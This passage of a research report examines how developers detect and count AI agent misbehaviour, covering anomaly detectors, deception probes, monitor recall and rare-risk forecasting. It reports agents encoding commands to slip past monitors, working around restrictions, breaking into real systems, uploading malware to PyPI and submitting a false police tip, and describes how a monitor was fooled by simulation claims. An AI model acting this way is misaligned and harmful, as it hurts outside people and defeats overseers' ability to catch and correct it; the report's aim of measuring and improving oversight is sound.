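| Qwen3-8B | 76.16% | 69.60% | 67.90% | 5.81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.07% | 68.97% | 70.43% | 5.54% |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.90% | 82.49% | 81.81% | 53.75% |

Training clearly helped, especially in finding the step where things went wrong, which would let an agent go back one step instead of starting again. But TrajAD was wrong about roughly one trajectory in six. The comparison also provides little evidence about larger models. Gemini Flash 1.5, without any training for the task, slightly outscored the specialised detector on Advani's artificial failures.

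TrajAD detected failures in household tasks almost as well when those tasks were left out of its training data, with an F1 score of 83.09% compared with 83.84% when they were included. The share of errors it located fell more, from 52.54% to 38.25%. However, the same procedure had created the failures in both the training and the test data, so the result shows transfer to new tasks but doesn't test transfer to new kinds of failure. Ye and colleagues' experiments give a reason not to assume the second kind of transfer, because training on one type of anomaly sometimes lowered recall on others.

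Most of these failures, such as looping or passing the wrong value to a tool, come from an agent doing its task badly and don't resemble deliberate misbehaviour. An agent that secretly copied customer records might do its official task perfectly, with only a few extra steps to make the copies. TrajAD could learn to treat such a trajectory as normal, because its normal examples all show competent work.

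The closest match is the agent that carries on when its task has become impossible. The researchers created these cases by removing a necessary tool or adding a conflicting restriction, then having the agent invent a plan anyway. An agent that works around a security restriction to finish its job would look somewhat similar, and the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records also involved models pursuing their assigned tasks. The examples may therefore help detect overeager agents, but they offer little evidence about an agent pursuing its own goal. The labels also don't record how much harm a failure would do, so the dataset doesn't distinguish a wasted search from a deleted database.

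### Probes for named conditions

An activation probe is the agent's equivalent of a meter for crowd pressure, because it watches for one condition and ignores everything else. The simplest kind computes

score = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is a list of activations, *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost.

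In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical symptoms. A language model wrote all the training conversations, but the tests included real medical notes, requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets used during development. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55% using up to a million times as much compute. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

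McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a filter that passes uncertain cases, those with scores closest to the median, to a language model. This suits their tests, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. For a rare danger, the median score would belong to an ordinary conversation, so an operator would do better to pass on the highest scores. The probe also detects where an error would matter, not whether the AI is misbehaving, and most high-stakes conversations will end well.

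Deception is closer to the danger itself. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on trajectories of real agents using tools under pressure. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified trajectories at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Even these figures overstate its performance, because the researchers counted false positives per turn and recall per trajectory. If errors were independent, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting.

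The agents in *AgentDecept* were versions of Gemini, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their replayed trajectories. The probe's score therefore reflects what a second model picks up from the text. This method is useful when a company won't share its model's activations, but it can't reveal anything that the text leaves out.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results so far. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a "knowing falsehood", the paper's term for a statement that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training data, the truth appears earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a model believes. The best probe reads activations from six layers and many words at once.

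To monitor an agent, researchers can add a question to the log after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They use a probe to score the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and subtract the second score from the first. Suppose an agent has secretly copied a file, and the probe gives 0.9 to "No" and 0.2 to "Yes". The difference of 0.7 suggests that "No" is the lie. For an honest agent, "Yes" should get the higher score.

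They tested this on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, such as sabotage, while doing ordinary work. On 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena, the probe's AUROC was 98.7%, slightly ahead of the 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second test, BashArena, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The leads are small, but the probe costs far less to run. (The monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, and the main comparison left out commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because they blocked too many requests.)

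Two models with different hidden goals provided a better test of whether the probe detects anything the text doesn't reveal. Both models denied having a particular goal, in the same words, but only one was lying, so no reader could tell from the text which denial was false. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%, and with a threshold set on other data it caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-positive rate. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, an earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting, so more varied training data or a more flexible probe seems to have made a real difference.

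Researchers disagree about how widely one probe for deception generalizes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained simple probes on true and false statements and tested them on ten datasets of deception. It argues for using separate probes for particular kinds of deception. *Rift* (2026), by contrast, describes each activation by its similarity to 48 reference examples, which puts models of different sizes on a common scale. It reports that a probe built on one family of models also detected lies in two others, and that the signal carried over between languages. But the lies in that study came from role-play and a bluffing game, and a model told to bluff may work differently from one that conceals something without being told to.

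The FIBS probes also needed some knowledge of the danger. On BashArena's long tasks, the general question about unrequested actions gave false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task". An operator who doesn't know what to ask about would have to use the general question and accept more false positives. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts include any reasoning, although most agents now reason at length before they act.

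### Is there a mechanism behind the probes?

Like crowd pressure, these probes are indirect measures, but none has a comparable mechanistic basis. Crowd pressure is calculated from quantities physically connected to the harm, whereas a probe's weights come from whichever pattern best separates the labelled examples. That pattern could reflect the lie itself or something that often accompanies lies in the training data, such as a prompt that pressures the model.

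Probes for deception are plausible because a model has to represent the truth somewhere to avoid it reliably, so its activations should contain a conflict between what it represents and what it writes. Nobody has derived from this where the conflict must appear or how large it must be, the way Gu and colleagues derived how a crowd's rhythm depends on its width. The identical denials are the best evidence that a probe can pick up more than the wording, but they don't establish that the same signal will appear in the next model.

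Keenan and colleagues come closer to giving a mechanism. They argue that a hidden behaviour must not disturb the model's ordinary performance, or users would notice it, so it has to depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary inputs. Random changes to the weights should then affect the hidden and ordinary behaviour separately, and their detector measures this. They support the argument with a proof and a small experiment. But it applies to behaviour that is separate from ordinary work, and gives no reason to expect the detector to flag an agent that uses its normal planning and coding skills for a bad purpose.

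A falsehood probe has a different limitation. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading, and an agent can do great damage without making a false statement. If the agent deletes a database because it misread its instructions, its answer "No, I did nothing the user did not ask for" is wrong but sincere.

Developers could at least test whether the pattern a probe detects helps cause a model to lie. They could strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running and check whether the model lies more or less often. If it does, the pattern is part of how the model produces lies, and there is more reason to trust the probe on untested tasks. Developers would need to repeat this experiment for each new model, and count the probe's false alarms on the model's ordinary work again.

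## How often AI agents misbehave in use, and what the counts can show

Some developers monitor their own agents in ordinary use and have published counts of what they found. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Of the tens of millions of trajectories it had read, about 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none raised an alert of the highest severity.

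The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get past other monitors, calling other versions of themselves to avoid a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal.

### What zero in ten million can show

If we cautiously take the number of trajectories to be ten million, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 3.3 million on the rate of severe events, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the monitor would have recognised every severe event. The table shows how the limit changes with the monitor's recall.

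| Monitor's recall | Upper limit on the rate | Severe events that ten million trajectories could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

A monitor with good average recall may still miss one kind of event every time. In that case, the monitor's results can't put an upper limit on how often that kind of event occurs, no matter how many trajectories it marks as clean.

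The trajectories also came from one company's coding work, so they can't set a limit on how often agents misbehave in other jobs, or on how often a model released the following month would. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, was outside the monitor's coverage. But 0.1% of ten million trajectories is 10,000, and unusual failures could plausibly occur in such uncommon set-ups.

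A count of severe events also depends on how people grade them. In one case, an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model began replying with instructions for whatever was sending the requests, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the requests stop, which could make this a serious incident rather than a curiosity.

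### Agreement with employees

OpenAI checked the monitor's recall in one way, by comparing its flags with employees' independent reports. The monitor flagged everything employees had reported, and more. But this comparison measures recall only on misbehaviour that employees noticed.

Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, with 100 cases obvious and 100 hard to see. The monitor catches 90 of the obvious cases and 10 of the others. Employees report 50 cases, all of them obvious, and the monitor has caught 45 of those. Its recall on employee reports is 90%, while its true recall is 50%. The two figures would match only if the monitor caught the same share of reported cases as of unreported ones.

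Critics of the March account raised a similar objection, asking how the monitor performed against behaviour designed to evade it. OpenAI's researchers replied that a model would first have to think of such an evasion, and its reasoning would probably reveal it. They also said it was a high priority to test the monitors on models trained to hide their reasoning. Their reply is reasonable for a model that writes down its plans, but the monitor's recall then depends on the model continuing to do so.

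On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a way to find failures that users don't report. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for signs that the user was not helped, such as a change in how the user responds, even if the user has not realised that anything is wrong. This should find more failures than complaints do, but it still depends on the user reacting, so it would miss an agent copying a file without the user seeing it.

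### Rates from one in five to one in 120 million

Published rates of agent misbehaviour vary enormously, largely because developers count different things and divide by different totals. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on tests in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

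Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins to real outside systems. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet.

| Where the cases came from | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
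| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they cover almost the same incidents. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no occasion to attack anybody, so including them lowered the rate but does not mean that any model was safer. AISI's rate is the most relevant for anyone planning a similar test, although it is uncertain (about 11% to 35%) because it comes from only 43 runs. It would be badly misleading as a rate for ordinary use, in which nobody asks the model to hack a network.

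The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the unit counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion (a single response from the model). Monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A long task can take hundreds of completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, this would happen at least once in about 5% of tasks with 500 completions.

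A single cause can also produce thousands of cases. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Any rate of misbehavior depends heavily on whether this counts as one incident or 17,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, but its monitors may still have detected it. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a simple alarm on its number of edits would have gone off.

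Later that month, OpenAI set out rules for disclosing such behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports from the previous six months. Case reports are more useful than a count for working out what went wrong. But readers can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many trajectories OpenAI searched and how it chose the six.

### Misses found months later

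On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

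ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter therefore prevented the harm without alerting anyone to the tip.

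The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the others, models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than its earlier hacking incidents. It described most cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

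These events were mild, but they are direct evidence that some misbehavior went undetected. For more than two months, a count of false statements that Claude had submitted to the police would wrongly have been zero. The search of 481 million transcripts doesn't contradict this, because it was a search for break-ins, not for false statements on public forms.

A more serious miss had come to light in August. Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set of them, so they were not examined. Staff found these transcripts while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that was going to investigate the incidents independently. They included a break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, about seven months earlier.

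Some monitors miss misbehavior even when they are given the right transcript. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic later replayed the incidents to its monitors, a new monitor that read the model's reasoning caught the other three but missed this one, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated the claim as true. A person reading an agent's reasoning could make the same mistake. In July Anthropic had said that the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation after a closer analysis.

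Other safeguards did better. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters against hacking that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Catching three out of three shows only that recall is above about 37%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic also developed the blocking monitors after the incidents, so replaying those incidents is a weaker test than trying the monitors on new ones.

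Testing before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company produced kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Monitoring real use worked well here because the company found the failures while few people had the model.

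### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not produced

A developer who asks a model each test question once learns only whether it misbehaved that time. If a question has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer, asking it once will almost certainly not reveal the problem, but asking it a million times would produce about 100 bad answers. Measuring that chance for each question gives much more information than counting bad answers.

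In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs from small language models that were too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which tests inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects for having chosen them. For example, suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in a million prompts in use but one in ten in the test. Each bad answer to such a prompt then counts as 1/100,000 of a bad answer. If 5% of these prompts produce bad answers and no others do, the estimate for ordinary use is 5% of one in a million, or one in 20 million.

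Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a different gap, between the few thousand queries in a test and the millions that follow release. The method gives each test query an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the query produces the behaviour in question. It then converts *p* to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above *ψ* falls roughly along a straight line:

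log(share above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*, with *a* negative.

The developer fits *a* and *b* to the top scores in the test and extends the line. In a deployment with *n* queries, the worst one should lie near the point where the share is 1/*n*, which gives

*ψ*ₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

This is the same kind of extrapolation as the earlier forecast of crowd density, applied to a model's worst queries. Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the following forecast.

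| Share of queries | Chance of the behaviour, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Even if a model looked perfectly safe in the test, one of its first million queries would be expected to produce the instructions about once in 15 tries.

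Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the line. They forecast the risk of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen risk and the total risk over all queries. The forecasts of the share of queries worked well in every setting, even for behaviour that had not appeared in the evaluation sample. A simpler method that assumed the scores follow a log-normal curve did much worse. Its moderate underestimates of the most extreme values led to extreme underestimates of how many queries would cross the threshold.

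The evidence has some gaps. Complete harmful answers were so improbable that Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of keywords that suggest a harmful answer for part of the test. In one setting, the average error was small because both the forecasts and the true values were tiny.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this work with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. It then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from queries nobody has tried. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of queries whose risk is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds *τ* is

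1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ.

In the invented example, one query in 100,000 carries a risk above one in 60. A deployment of 100,000 queries has about a 63% chance of including such a query, and a deployment of 500,000 has about a 99% chance.

Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst query or a new product attracts different users. The methods also need someone to name the behaviour and recognise it in the output, so a forecast for weapon instructions does not cover false tips to the police.

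Estimating a probability by repeated runs is quick when a model writes a paragraph but can be slow when it acts as an agent. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours. A developer can save time by restarting a recorded run from a critical moment, as Anthropic did. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, which suggests that it had stopped partly by luck.

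### Staged misbehaviour and real misbehaviour

Since real cases are so few, developers also measure their monitors' recall on misbehaviour they have provoked in tests. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, so these cases may not represent how the models behave in real use.

It is hard to say how a model's suspicion that it is being tested biases the results. The model may behave better than usual, which would hide the danger, or worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have refused on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also said that its environment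 was simulated when it was attacking real systems, so such a statement is poor evidence of what a model would do if it were wrong about being in a simulation.

Staged cases can also make a monitor less reliable. If most of the examples used to tune it contain remarks about a simulation, the monitor may learn to look for those remarks and miss an agent that makes none. It may also learn to treat whatever follows them as harmless, which is how the PyPI incident got past the monitor that read the model's reasoning.

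Real transcripts are a better basis for testing monitors. Anthropic edited the transcript of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran Mythos 5 from the edited version. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer could test monitors on many such variations, but they would all come from a handful of incidents, so high recall on them would be little evidence that the monitors could catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

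### What a developer would need to state a miss rate

OpenAI may already have some of the evidence needed to estimate its monitor's recall. Many of the monitor's 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, so the count is hard to interpret as a measure of real misbehaviour but could help measure recall. Suppose 600 of the alerts came from tests. Recall on those tests would be about 97% if staff had run 620 of them, but 30% if they had run 2,000. Outsiders could estimate recall if OpenAI published the number of tests for each kind of misbehaviour. The estimate would be more informative if the testers had tried to evade the monitor and had hidden their tests among ordinary work.

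The developer also needs to look for misses in trajectories that raised no alert. The obvious way is to review a random sample, but the sample has to be large. Suppose a monitor has found 200 real cases in ten million trajectories, and reviewers check 30,000 of the others without finding one. By the rule of three, there could still be one miss in every 10,000 trajectories, or 1,000 in total, so recall could be as low as 17%. To show that there are fewer than 20 misses, which would put recall above about 91%, reviewers would have to check 1.5 million trajectories without finding a miss.

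Reviewers have less to check if they look only at trajectories where the event was possible. Suppose the danger is theft of customer data, and only 50,000 of the trajectories without an alert had access to such data. Reviewers could check a random 30,000 of those. If there were four missed thefts, the chance that all of them fell outside the sample would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Reviewers who found no thefts could therefore be fairly confident that at most three were missed, which would put recall at 98% or higher. This works only if the list of trajectories with access is complete, and Anthropic's first search went wrong at that step.

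Reviewers need information that the monitor didn't have, or they may repeat its mistakes. Network records show what an agent sent and where, even if it wrote that it was in a simulation. A list of every form that agents had submitted to outside websites would probably have revealed the Philadelphia tip much sooner. Outside investigators help for the same reason. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

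Finally, the developer should publish when each event happened and when somebody found it. The Philadelphia tip took 72 days to find, and the January break-in took about seven months. If delays like these are typical, a report on the past three months will leave out many events from that period, and the developer should revise its figures as more are found.
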